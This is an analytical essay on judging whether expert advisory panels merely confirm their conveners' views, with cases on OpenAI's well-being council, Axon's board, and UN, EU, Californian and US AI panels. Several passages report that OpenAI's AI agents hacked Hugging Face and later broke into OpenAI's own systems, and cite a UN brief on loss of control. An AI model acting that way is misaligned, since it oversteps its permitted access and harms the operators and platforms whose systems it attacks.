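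The eight questions look more reliable in hindsight than they are. After the new vaccine committee had voted, its roster seemed to explain the result. But most of the cases behind the questions are well known because something went wrong. Committees that had short searches and like-minded members but gave good advice did not attract lawsuits or historians, so the questions will fit the famous failures better than they fit the next panel.

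Another mistake is to call a panel stacked because one dislikes its verdict. Answering the questions before the panel reports helps, but a critic of the convener may still see a biased charter where a supporter sees a clear one. Two people who disagree about the policy can answer the questions separately and compare their answers. They can settle some differences by checking documents, such as who employs the secretariat. If documents can't settle a difference, the question is too vague and needs a definition. Spithoff and colleagues went through several rounds of testing before their reviewers had workable definitions of the seven flags.

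Conveners can also learn which questions people use to judge a panel. The easiest response is to adopt the visible signs of independence, for instance by inviting nominations and ignoring them, appointing one critic to a panel of 15, or granting a right of dissent that no member will want to use. Labels can also make a panel look more independent than it is. GAO found that panel members labeled "representatives" were escaping conflict-of-interest review.

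In the worked forecast, the right to publish dissent counts in the panel's favour because only 30% of confirmatory panels have it. If half of the other confirmatory panels adopted it for show, the share would rise to 65% and the multiplier from 0.4 to 0.87. The panel's chance of being confirmatory would then be 77%, but a forecast using the old multiplier would still put it at 61%.

A forecaster should therefore give most weight to arrangements that would harm the convener's interests if the members disagreed, such as letting an opponent veto members or setting a binding publication date before the decision. Gaming the signs can still do good, because a member may use a real right of dissent even if the convener granted it only for the sake of appearances.

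Hand-picked panels sometimes reject the convener's position. In the worked example, a rejection would cut the chance that the panel is confirmatory from 61% to 16%, and the chance that the convener's position is sound from 50% to 15%. The forecast was not necessarily wrong, because it left a 39% chance that the panel was independent, and even Panel B rejects one unsound position in ten. But it would be a mistake to explain the rejection away by insisting that the panel was packed. A forecaster should also check that the convener wanted a yes, since a minister who no longer supports a project may welcome a panel that recommends dropping it.

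### How to test the questions

Forecasters could test whether the questions work by publishing forecasts for a set of newly formed panels and scoring them later. Legal scholars and political scientists did this for the US Supreme Court in *The supreme court forecasting project*, in which Ruger, Kim and colleagues collected predictions for every case in the term that began in 2002 before it was argued. A statistical model that used only general features of each case predicted 75% of the outcomes correctly, while legal specialists predicted 59.1%. A simple list of features can therefore beat expert judgement, at least for a court.

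Later models do somewhat better. Stiglitz (2026), in *The Predictable Court*, trained a language model on fifteen years of Supreme Court material and tested it on the term that began in 2024, where it predicted 82% of case outcomes and 74% of individual votes. It was also well calibrated, meaning that outcomes it gave a 75% chance happened about 75% of the time. Panels will be harder to predict because a new panel, unlike the justices, has no past votes to learn from.

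A fair test would include every panel formed in a given period, so that nobody could pick only the notorious ones. The roughly 1,000 US committees described in the Congressional Research Service's *Creating a Federal Advisory Committee in the Executive Branch* would be convenient to use because many must publish records. The forecasters should leave out panels that review grants, which accounted for 47% of the members on GAO's list in 1998. For each remaining panel, they would record the convener's position and its source, answer the eight questions, and publish a probability that the panel will endorse the position. They would also need to decide in advance how to count a partial endorsement, such as the Bush council's moratorium on research cloning, and a report that never appears.

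The usual measure for such forecasts is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast and the result, with an endorsement counted as 1 and anything else as 0. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 79% scores 0.04 if the panel endorses the position and 0.62 if it doesn't. The score to beat comes from ignoring the questions and forecasting the average endorsement rate for every panel. For FDA's device panels, forecasting 88% every time would have scored 0.11, which leaves little room for improvement. The test would be more informative on subjects where panels often disagree with their conveners.

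A test of the forecasts would also need many panels. If half of conveners' positions are sound, panels with a 61% chance of being confirmatory should endorse their conveners about 79% of the time, and panels with a 20% chance about 63% of the time. The forecasters would need roughly 125 panels in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. Collecting that many would probably take several years or the cooperation of several countries.

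Even a successful test would show only that the questions predict agreement, and a panel may agree with its convener because the convener is right. For a few important panels, a university or foundation could pay for a second panel, chosen by someone other than the convener, and give it the same question and papers. If the official panels with the most warning signs also differed most from the second panels, it would be hard to explain the pattern by saying that the conveners were right. The particulate experts whom EPA dismissed did something similar in 2019, though a neutral body had not chosen them either.

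Project Meridian, a Pentagon panel on future weapons, would be a good panel to forecast first because its report is due on 28 January 2027. Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, commissioned it on 30 September 2026 to identify the weapons and technologies American forces will need and propose ways to develop them. According to CREW, Public Citizen and POGO's *Complaint* (2026), a lawsuit by three watchdog groups, the panel has met at least twice behind closed doors, and its members include Elon Musk and Palmer Luckey, who lead companies with large defence contracts. Scott Amey of POGO said in Federal News Network's *Pentagon sued over its Project Meridian advisory committee* (2026) that the department was presenting the group as "some kind of contractor-like service", although Hegseth's memo did not describe it that way.

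This is the plaintiffs' account, but if it is right, the answer to question 1 is yes for at least two members. It is harder to write a forecast that could turn out wrong. A good one would name a product that a member's company sells and a rival approach that it doesn't, and give the probability that the report prefers the product. "The report will recommend new technology" is a weaker forecast because the memo asks for that, so it is nearly certain to come true whoever the members are.

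## Are the advisory bodies of AI companies confirmatory?

The Federal Advisory Committee Act doesn't cover companies' own panels, so outsiders mostly know only what an AI company chooses to announce about its advisers. But in March 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported what an advisory council had privately told OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. The advice was unwelcome, and we can compare it with the signs that were public when OpenAI appointed the council's members.

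### OpenAI's council and the plan for erotica

In 2025 OpenAI began consulting experts in mental health, youth development and human-computer interaction. OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) described them as a council that would advise on the company's products, research and policies, and added that OpenAI "remains accountable for the choices we make". OpenAI named the members on 14 October in *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025). There were eight, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI forms Expert Council to guide well-being in AI*. They included David Bickham, who studies how social media affects young people's mental health, and Robert Ross, a former paediatrician who had run a large health foundation.

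Hours later Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced on X that ChatGPT would allow erotica for adults, a plan that became known as adult mode. He had not warned the company's staff, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*. When critics objected, he replied that OpenAI was "not the elected moral police of the world" and compared the plan to the way cinemas treat R-rated films, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reported in Fortune.

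OpenAI's position was therefore public on the same day as the list of council members. The council had met only once by then, to introduce its members to OpenAI's teams, according to the Ars Technica article *OpenAI unveils “wellness” council; suicide prevention expert not included*. OpenAI may have consulted individual members beforehand, but the council as a body had little chance to advise on adult mode before Altman announced it.

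In January 2026 OpenAI briefed the council on the plan, and the members unanimously opposed it. They warned that erotic chats could make people emotionally dependent on ChatGPT and that minors would find ways to access them. One member, citing users who had killed themselves after becoming attached to the chatbot, said that OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach". The company had already told the members that it meant to go ahead. The Decoder describes their response as a vote, while Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video* describes it as a unanimous warning.

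The warning about minors looks well founded. OpenAI planned to estimate users' ages from their behaviour, and at one point its system misclassified about 12% of minors as adults. With around 100 million users under 18 each week, that error rate would affect about 12 million young people. OpenAI told the Journal that its system performed to industry standards and that no such system could be foolproof.

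### What the signs would have predicted

The table applies the eight questions from the previous section to what an outsider could have known in mid-October 2025.

| Question | What was public | Warning sign? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Would members gain from a yes? | Mostly university and hospital researchers; no declarations of interests | Unclear |
| 2. Did the convener alone choose them? | Yes, and it had already consulted many of them | Yes |
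| 3. Had most members backed the plan? | No sign that any had | No |
| 4. Had the convener dismissed members or skipped its procedure? | A new body, with no procedure to skip | No |
| 5. Did the charter rule out an unwelcome answer? | No charter; the topics included safeguards for sensitive situations | Unclear |
| 6. Would the convener's staff write the draft? | OpenAI announced no report | Doesn't apply |
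| 7. Could members publish a dissent, and were their seats safe? | No rules on either | Yes |
| 8. Could the convener withhold the advice? | Nothing obliged OpenAI to publish it | Yes |

Using the invented figures from the worked forecast, a forecaster would start from a 30% chance that the council was confirmatory, raise it to 46% because selection was closed, and raise it again to 71% because members had no right to publish a dissent. The members' records would lower it to 41% if only 20% of confirmatory panels, compared with 70% of independent ones, had no known supporter of the convener's plan.

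A forecaster who stopped there would still have given the council about a 71% chance of backing adult mode. The method assumes that even an independent panel agrees with its convener 55% of the time. That figure was far too high for this plan, because several members had spent their careers on the mental health of children and teenagers. Anyone who asked how they would feel about a chatbot that writes erotica would have given a much lower number. The eight questions cover reasons a panel might agree, so a forecaster should look just as hard for reasons it might disagree.

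The same point weakens the council's verdict as evidence against adult mode, since specialists in psychological harm tend to notice it. But the members did not all lean one way. Andrew Przybylski, an Oxford psychologist, is well known for research that found only small links between teenagers' screen use and their well-being. If Przybylski joined the objection, as the reports of unanimity imply, distrust of technology does not fully explain it.

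Ars Technica's headline criticism in October was that the council had no expert on suicide prevention. The complaint was reasonable, but it would not have predicted the council's advice well, because a member raised suicide anyway. Missing expertise may matter more for technical questions, such as how ChatGPT should respond to someone in crisis, than for questions where most clinicians would see the danger.

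With the invented figures, the council's unanimous objection lowers the chance that it was confirmatory from 41% to about 8%. But this is only one verdict, and we know of it because someone told a reporter. Reporters have more reason to cover a council that opposes its company than one that approves a new notification, while OpenAI has more reason to publicize approval. The public record of a company's council will therefore tend to contain agreements that the company announced and disagreements that someone leaked.

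### Members without a publication of their own

On 27 February 2026, the month after the council objected, OpenAI published *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). It credited the council's experts with helping on a coming feature that would let adults name a trusted contact for times when they might need support, but did not mention their opposition to adult mode. The post was about other work, so the omission may not have been deliberate, but it would have left readers thinking that the council and the company were on good terms.

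The members had no publication in which to correct that impression. OpenAI had announced no reports, minutes or statements by the council, and had promised only that it would keep "sharing what comes out of this work". Members might have spoken to the press as individuals, but OpenAI has not published any rule on whether they may, so an adviser has to guess the consequences of objecting publicly.

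Outsiders also could not learn much from the council's silence. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a council is as likely to oppose a feature as to back it, and that its company announces half of the endorsements and none of the objections. If the company announces nothing, the chance that the council objected rises from 50% to 67%. But outsiders can infer this only if they know that the company asked the council. In February, nobody outside could tell whether the council had objected to adult mode or had never discussed it.

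A June 2026 copy of OpenAI's council page does not list two of the original members, Przybylski and the Stanford psychiatrist Sara Johansen. OpenAI does not appear to have explained the change. People leave such bodies for many ordinary reasons, but the company announced no terms of office, so an outsider can't tell whether a member resigned or their term expired.

### Did the objection change anything?

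OpenAI first planned to launch adult mode in December 2025 and then in the first quarter of 2026. In early March it postponed the launch again, saying it wanted to focus on work that mattered to more users. The Journal's story followed, and on 25 March the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had shelved the plan indefinitely.

The council was one of several opponents of OpenAI's plan for an erotic chatbot. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) suggests that investors may have been decisive, since some of them saw little profit in the feature and a large risk to OpenAI's reputation. Engineers were also struggling to make the models produce legal erotica without illegal scenarios. AFP's *OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot* (2026) mentions pushback from staff and investors but not from the council.

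OpenAI said it wanted long-term research on sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding. This is some evidence of the council's influence, because emotional dependence had been one of the members' two main worries. But OpenAI kept working on adult mode for weeks after hearing these worries. The leak may have influenced the company more than the advice did, because investors and the public learned from it that the company's own experts opposed the plan.

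OpenAI has not cancelled adult mode. In September, *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026), in the Brazilian newspaper Crítica, reported that the feature had no launch date but was still under consideration, and there seems to have been no further news by early December. If OpenAI revives the plan, a forecaster could check whether the people who objected in January are still on the council.

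### Google's council and Axon's board

Google's external council was much shorter-lived. On 26 March 2019 the company named eight members of an Advanced Technology External Advisory Council to discuss hard questions under its AI principles, such as facial recognition. The council was to meet four times that year, and Google promised to publish a summary of the discussions. On paper this was better than OpenAI's arrangement, because outsiders would have known when to expect a summary.

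The council never met. More than 2,000 Google employees signed a petition against the appointment of Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, because of her positions on transgender people and immigration. Critics also objected to the appointment of a drone company's head. The privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti withdrew, and on 4 April Google dissolved the council, saying it couldn't function as the company had wanted.

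The council gave no advice, so we can't use it to test whether the signs work. People argued over who deserved a seat, not over whether the members would agree with Google, and the members' views were unusually varied for a company's panel. Google could have replaced or defended the members people objected to, but closing the council was easier, and nothing in its founding announcement prevented that.

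The ethics board of Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, lasted four years. Axon had picked the members, but several were academics and lawyers known for criticising police technology. In 2019 the board advised against putting facial recognition on body cameras, and Axon agreed. The board published its reports through the Policing Project, a centre at New York University's law school. An outsider in 2022 could therefore have seen that the board was able to oppose a product and that its objections would be made public.

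That spring Axon asked the board about a small trial in which police would use drones armed with Tasers. The board voted 8 to 4 against it. A few weeks later, after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, announced a much broader plan to put such drones in schools and other places that might be attacked. Within days nine members had resigned and published the earlier vote and their reasons, and Axon had paused the project.

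Axon's board had no more formal power than OpenAI's council, and both companies went ahead after hearing the advice. The main difference was how the public learned of the objections. Axon's board had a recorded vote, a history of publishing and members willing to leave together, so its objection became public within days of the company's announcement. OpenAI's council members objected in January, three months after Altman's announcement, and the public heard about it in March from unnamed sources.

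The resignations removed the people most likely to object to Axon's next product and left Axon free to appoint others.

### Bodies that can bind the company

Some bodies at AI companies can do more than advise. The table sets them beside the others.

| Body | Who chose its members | Power over the company | Who publishes its views |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's well-being council | OpenAI | Advice only | OpenAI, if anyone |
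| Google's 2019 council | Google | Advice only | Google planned a summary |
| Axon's ethics board | Axon | Advice only | The board |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | OpenAI's board, from among its directors | Can hold back a release | OpenAI |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Anthropic at first, then the trustees | Elects directors | No regular reports |
| METR's 2026 investigation | OpenAI chose the reviewer | None | METR, after OpenAI's redactions |

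OpenAI's board created the Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, with Altman as a member. He left that September, and Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair. The committee can delay a model's release until OpenAI has dealt with its safety concerns. When OpenAI restructured in 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained commitments about the committee's role, so the company can't quietly abolish it as Google abolished its council.

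OpenAI has to act on an objection from its Safety and Security Committee, whereas a company can ignore an adviser's. This protects the public even if nobody outside hears of the disagreement, but it doesn't make the committee's approval any easier to interpret. Zico Kolter, who chairs the committee, told the Associated Press in November 2025 that it could ask for delays, but would not say whether it had ever held up a release, because its proceedings were confidential. When a new model appears, outsiders know that the committee did not stop it, but can't tell whether it ever stops any.

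A company also has more reason to care who sits on a committee whose decisions bind it. The committee's members are directors of the organisation they oversee. This gives them access and legal duties that an outside professor lacks, but it makes them partly responsible for the plans they review. A forecaster should ask how they were chosen and what interests they have, as with any adviser.

Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, announced its Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023. The trustees hold a special class of shares that lets them elect a majority of the company's directors, and they are not allowed to have a financial stake in Anthropic. The company chose the first trustees, and the trustees choose their successors. Anthropic disclosed that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the arrangement without the trustees' consent.

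The word "confirmatory" doesn't fit the trust well, because the trustees don't give verdicts on particular plans. If they were too friendly to the company, it would show in their choice of directors, and perhaps only years later, when those directors faced a difficult decision. The ban on financial stakes is reassuring on question 1 but less so on question 3, since a company would naturally pick first trustees who broadly shared its outlook.

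### Inviting reviewers in

A company can also ask an outside organisation to investigate a past incident. In July 2026 OpenAI's AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and OpenAI let investigators examine the agents' behaviour. Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, did the work with a researcher from Redwood Research, another nonprofit. METR published the results as *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

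According to METR's summary of the terms, reprinted on the blog beSpacific (2026), the three investigators spent six days on OpenAI's premises. OpenAI had planned on two days, but invited them back twice when the data proved too limited. The investigators could not run the model mainly responsible for the attack. OpenAI said it had closed that model to its own researchers too.

METR took no payment from OpenAI, as is its standard policy. OpenAI did cover the investigators' computing, which METR valued at about $400,000. None of that money went to the reviewers, so it gave them little reason to please OpenAI. They had a stronger reason to stay on good terms, because OpenAI would decide whether to give them access next time.

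METR's investigators concentrated on the week from 7 to 13 July. Their scope excluded earlier incidents during training, the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems, OpenAI's own investigation, and its plans to fix the problem. This is a warning sign on question 5, because one of the least welcome findings would have been that OpenAI had responded badly, and the investigators had no remit to consider that. The narrow scope doesn't show that their answers to the questions within it were too kind.

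The publication terms were much better than the council's. METR published the report on its own website under the investigators' names. OpenAI could redact it, but METR stated that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to the conclusions. Readers can't check that statement, but METR would risk its reputation by making it falsely. OpenAI's council had no comparable way to tell the public what the company had left out.

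OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes a longer programme that the company began in November with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. The programme's protocols cover disputes, conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and publication. The details to look for are who makes the final decision in a dispute and how long OpenAI can delay a critical report.

### Why companies keep advice private

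Companies seldom explain why they don't publish what their advisers tell them, but several reasons seem plausible. Advisers are more useful if they can see unreleased products, which companies want to keep from competitors. A safety review may describe a weakness that attackers could use before the company has fixed it. Members may want privacy, especially after what happened to the people Google appointed. And a company may feel that, because it has to answer for the decision, its advisers' advice is one input among many, like a memo from its own staff.

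As with government panels, these are good reasons to withhold details or delay publication for a while, but not to hide the members' final position. In January, OpenAI could have published one sentence saying that the council opposed adult mode, without giving competitors anything of value.

Fear of lawsuits is probably a stronger motive for keeping expert warnings private than companies would like to admit. When OpenAI shelved adult mode, it faced at least eight suits alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to users' deaths, and a published warning from its own experts would have helped anyone who later sued over adult mode. But privacy is only partial protection, since a court can order a company to hand over its records. The company is also in a worse position if a warning it kept private comes out after someone has been hurt.

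## What do the signs say about AI panels convened by governments and the United Nations?

Before applying the eight questions to a public AI panel, we need to know what its convener already thought. This is easy to tell when a company has announced a product, but harder with public conveners, partly because some are groups of governments that disagree with each other. The table lists the conveners in order from the vaguest position to the clearest.

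| Body | Convener's position beforehand | Who chose the members | How outsiders learn of disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel, from 2026 | None in the General Assembly; the Secretary-General wanted shared rules | The Secretary-General proposed them, the Assembly appointed them | The panel reports a "broad consensus" without names |
| International AI Safety Report, from 2023 | Advanced AI could do catastrophic harm | Britain chose the chair; countries nominated advisers | The text describes disputes without names |
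| EU expert group, 2018 to 2019 | Europe should use more AI and make it trustworthy | The European Commission | One member wrote a newspaper article |
| California working group, 2024 to 2025 | Against one bill, but open to other rules | The governor | Public comments on a draft |
| US Super Intelligence Force, 2026 | Against "robust regulation" | The president | No rule announced |

### How the UN chose its scientific panel

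The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. Its resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), assigns 40 experts a yearly report on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts, plus shorter briefs whenever they think one is needed. The reports must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", and the panel may not consider military AI.

The Assembly's member states disagree about how dangerous AI is, but the Secretary-General, António Guterres, who proposed the panel's members, has a view of his own. In 2023 he said he favoured the idea of an international agency for AI, similar to the one for nuclear energy. Introducing the panel's first report in July 2026, he told governments "do not wait", according to the transcript in *Hybrid briefing by the UN Secretary-General*. So the view the panel might confirm is that AI is advancing faster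 than the safeguards and that countries soon need shared rules. Since the panel is not allowed to recommend rules, it can openly support only the first part.

The selection for the UN panel was more open than for most panels in earlier sections. According to the United Nations' *FAQ*, a five-week open call drew more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries. Guterres proposed 40 names, and the Assembly appointed them in February 2026. The resolution allows no more than two members from the same country or the same employer, and it bars UN staff.

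But none of the published criteria concerned what candidates thought about AI. With 65 applicants for each seat, the organisers could have met every criterion with a panel of optimists or a panel of pessimists. The Philippine newspaper Inquirer reported that the United States complained about "the nontransparent way" the UN had chosen the panel. Guterres said that there had been an independent review of the candidates, but the three reviewers were the UN's telecommunications agency, its digital office and UNESCO, which are all part of the UN.

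The panel's members elected its two chairs, the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the Philippine journalist Maria Ressa. Bengio's position was well known, since he had publicly warned in 2023 that AI could cause human extinction, but Guterres, the convener, did not choose him or Ressa.

### Who writes the panel's reports

The panel's secretariat is a mixed sign. Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, writes in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that governments did not want to give the secretariat job to the UN's digital office, which has policies of its own to promote. The office's head coordinates the secretariat anyway. But according to the FAQ, the secretariat does not direct the scientific work, and the UN does not review or approve the findings.

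The drafting arrangements are reassuring. Three people from the United Nations University helped edit and draft the first report, and they answered to the panel on its content, which is close to what the Norwegian chair demanded of the finance ministry's secretaries. Nine officials from UN bodies also served as rapporteurs.

Governments don't approve the text either, whereas they go through the summary of each report from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) line by line. Oweke explains that developing countries wanted governments to have more say over the AI panel and richer countries opposed this. The compromise was a resolution with no rules of procedure, so the members have to write their own.

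The resolution also allows the Assembly to decide whether to continue the panel during a review in the session that begins in September 2027, although members' three-year terms run until early 2029. The next annual report is due before governments meet on 3 and 4 May 2027, a few months ahead of that session. Members who want the panel to continue have some reason not to offend the governments that will decide.

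### What the panel has said so far

The panel published its preliminary report on 1 July 2026, four months after its first meeting. It mainly warned that safeguards can't keep pace with what AI systems can do. This suited Guterres, but anyone reading the research that spring could have reached the same conclusion, so it is little help in judging whether the panel only confirms what its convener already thinks.

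The report also makes it hard to judge how strongly the members agreed. In its disclaimer, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) described a broad consensus and added that "no member is expected to endorse every single point". At the launch, though, Ressa called the contents "the minimum we all agree on". If Ressa was right, even the least alarmed member supports every alarming sentence, which makes those sentences stronger evidence. If the disclaimer is right, some members may reject any given sentence, and readers can't tell which sentences are disputed or by how many members.

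Outside critics thought the panel leaned towards the interests of its best-known members. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, pointed out that it gave most attention to the most advanced systems and catastrophic risks, and less to harms from AI already in use. They wanted the panel to explain how it had ranked its topics, though they did not doubt its members' integrity. They also noted that the panel had criticised developers for assessing their own systems, then relied heavily on developers' evidence about what those systems can do. One of the critics, Virginia Dignum, had served on the earlier UN body that proposed the panel, so she was not opposed to its creation.

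Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, objected that the panel's definition of AI hides the people who design these systems. A definition can bias conclusions as a loaded charter can, because a reader who thinks of AI as something that acts by itself will look for ways to contain it before asking who built it. The panel's members wrote this definition themselves, so it shows their leanings more than the convener's.

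The first thematic brief, released on 21 September, examined the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. The members found that stopping the incident did not show that people can reliably control such agents, and that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling" (United Nations' *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026)). They did not predict a severe loss of control. According to Oweke, briefs get less scientific scrutiny than annual reports. The panel released this one as an unedited advance version while world leaders were meeting in New York.

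### The conflict-of-interest allegations

Four days later, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that the panel had close ties to donors who financed OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the UN had acknowledged conflicts of interest.

UN documents allow a partial check. The resolution requires candidates to disclose financial, professional and personal interests when they are nominated and to keep doing so after appointment. It doesn't provide for members to withdraw from topics in which they have a stake, so the UN can acknowledge a conflict without anyone having broken the rules. It also doesn't require the UN to publish the disclosures, and outsiders can't see them. By contrast, the European Medicines Agency publishes each expert's declaration in a searchable database, as Tucker and colleagues pointed out in July.

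The panel's donors, who are named publicly, are the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund that grew out of technology wealth. The report gives no amounts or conditions, although the secretariat wrote that the panel could not have done its job without these donors. The documents don't show who funds the members' own research institutes, where many ties between academics and technology investors would arise.

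Some members' ties to AI companies were visible from the day of the appointments. The United Nations' *Panel Members* lists one member who leads a Microsoft laboratory and others who hold senior posts at Google DeepMind, Meta, Salesforce and the Russian bank Sberbank. At least five of the 40 members therefore work for large companies that develop AI. Ukraine abstained from the vote on the appointments because of the member from Sberbank, according to UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*. Five members have more influence on a panel that works by consensus than on one that votes, where the others could easily outvote them.

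It is harder to say which way the ties would bias members. The September brief treated an incident at OpenAI as a warning about how the whole industry trains its agents, which members trying to please the companies would be unlikely to do. But some early backers of OpenAI and Anthropic also pay for research on catastrophic risks from AI, so a researcher who depends on their funding might have more reason to stress those risks than to play them down. Published declarations would let readers consider both possibilities for each member.

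On the eight questions, the UN panel does well on selection, drafting and control of publication, and badly on disclosure of interests and on dissent. We put the chance that it is confirmatory at about 20%, below the 30% starting point in the worked forecast. The bigger problem is that its members may share a narrow range of views for reasons unrelated to Guterres, whose term ends on 31 December 2026. The May 2027 report will almost certainly repeat that safeguards lag behind, so that finding would be a poor test. A better test is whether the members publish a minority view on any major question, and we think there is about a 25% chance that they will.

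### Other UN bodies on AI

The UN has also convened AI bodies whose tasks more clearly favored one conclusion. In October 2023 Guterres set up a High-level Advisory Body of 39 experts to "analyse and advance recommendations for the international governance of AI" (UN ODET's *Global Cooperation on AI Governance*). Members who thought that AI needed no international governance would have struggled to write that report. The body proposed seven measures, including the scientific panel and a global dialogue between governments, but stopped short of recommending the agency that Guterres had said he liked.

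In July 2026 the UN and its telecommunications agency convened the AI for Good Global Commission. Common Dreams reported that its co-chairs were Rwandan president Paul Kagame and Salesforce chief executive Marc Benioff, and that the head of Amazon was a member. The commission's name implies a favorable view of AI, and several of its members profit from selling AI. Questions 1 and 5 alone are enough reason to doubt that it will recommend using less AI.

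### The International AI Safety Report

Bengio also chairs the International AI Safety Report. According to Bengio in *The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, thirty countries, the EU and the UN agreed to commission it at Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023. The governments had already stated their position in a joint declaration at the summit, which warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most advanced models. The British government chose Bengio, who had already given similar warnings.

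The countries nominate an expert advisory panel, which comments on drafts, but a separate group of researchers led by Bengio writes the text. An adviser can object to a sentence but can't veto it on a government's behalf. The secretariat sits within Britain's AI Security Institute, which exists because the government thinks advanced AI is risky. A report that found the risks trivial would have been awkward for the secretariat's staff.

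The 2025 International AI Safety Report acknowledged that its experts disagreed on several questions, including major ones, and it often describes what different researchers believe. But readers don't learn how many of the experts took each side, or who they were, so they can't tell an even split from a single dissenter.

Two reports led by the same person are not two independent opinions. If two panels like Panel A, the invented independent panel, endorsed a position without consulting each other, the first endorsement would raise a reader's belief from 50% to 77% and the second would raise it to 92%. If the second panel only repeated the first one's judgement, belief should stay at 77%. The UN panel has 39 other members, so its agreement should leave belief somewhere between those two figures. According to Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers Of*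 (2026), Bengio named autonomous agents as a key emerging risk at a February 2026 session on the Safety Report. Seven months later, the UN panel published its first brief, which was about agents. Many researchers shared that worry by then, so Bengio's influence is only one possible explanation, but governments shouldn't count the two bodies as separate confirmations.

### The EU's expert group and Thomas Metzinger

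In June 2018 the European Commission appointed 52 people to a High-Level Expert Group on AI and asked them for ethics guidelines and policy recommendations. Two months earlier it had announced its AI strategy, under which Europe would invest more in AI, use it more widely, and give it an ethical and legal framework that people could trust. The group's chair, Pekka Ala-Pietilä, was a former president of Nokia.

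Thomas Metzinger, a German philosopher in the group, attacked the guidelines in the newspaper Der Tagesspiegel in April 2019, when the Commission published them. He called them "ethics washing", meaning ethical language that serves mainly to delay regulation. He counted only four ethicists among the 52 members and said industry had far too much influence. He had worked on a list of red lines, uses of AI that Europe should never allow, such as autonomous weapons and the scoring of citizens by the state. He wrote that Ala-Pietilä had asked to remove the word "non-negotiable", and that other members then wanted to drop the phrase "red lines". The published guidelines listed "critical concerns" instead.

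Some of these criticisms have good answers. Metzinger himself thought the guidelines were the best of their kind in the world. The Commission published a draft for public comment and received more than 500 responses. In June 2019 the same group recommended a ban on mass scoring of individuals, and the EU's AI Act of 2024 prohibited several forms of social scoring, so any attempt by the Commission to use the group to head off regulation failed.

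But these replies don't dispute Metzinger's account of the drafting, in which a majority with commercial interests softened the text. Someone could have predicted that from the roster in 2018. The group did not reject the Commission's view that Europe should use more AI, and its task gave it little opportunity to. We know about the argument only because one member was willing to write about it.

### California's working group

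On 29 September 2024 Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, vetoed a bill that would have required developers of the largest AI models to test them and guard against catastrophic harm. He objected that the bill singled out models by their size and cost, even when their uses were harmless, and he asked for rules based on evidence. The same day he announced that several experts would help the state develop such rules. One of them, the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, had publicly opposed the bill the month before.

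Governor Newsom had picked the members, and one of the group's leaders had already agreed with him, so a forecaster could have confidently predicted that the group would not tell him he should have signed the bill. It did not. In June 2025 the three leaders, Li, Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment, published a report that took no position on particular bills and warned against relying only on the computing power used to train a model.

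They also went further than a friendly panel needed to. They wrote that the evidence of serious risks had grown since the veto. They recommended that developers disclose more about safety, that outsiders test models, and that the law protect whistleblowers. In September 2025 Newsom signed a narrower law that requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents.

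Newsom opposed this particular bill but supported some regulation, so the report could agree with him and still ask for rules that many companies disliked. The group also published a draft in March and invited comments before finishing the report. The group looks more independent than its roster suggested, but nobody can know what it would have recommended if Newsom had signed the bill.

### The Super Intelligence Force

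On 4 October 2026 Donald Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its members include JD Vance, the vice president, and Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary (Carter, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, 2026). Trump announced it after meeting the leaders of the country's largest AI companies (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, 2026). According to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), the Force will consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies.

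The administration does not appear to have published a charter, a full list of members or a reporting date, and the Force does not seem to have reported by early December. The known members all hold federal office, so the Federal Advisory Committee Act probably doesn't apply and the Force can meet in private. Hearing from companies one at a time wouldn't change that. Asking a fixed group of executives to write recommendations together would be much closer to what Judge Young ruled unlawful in the Climate Working Group case.

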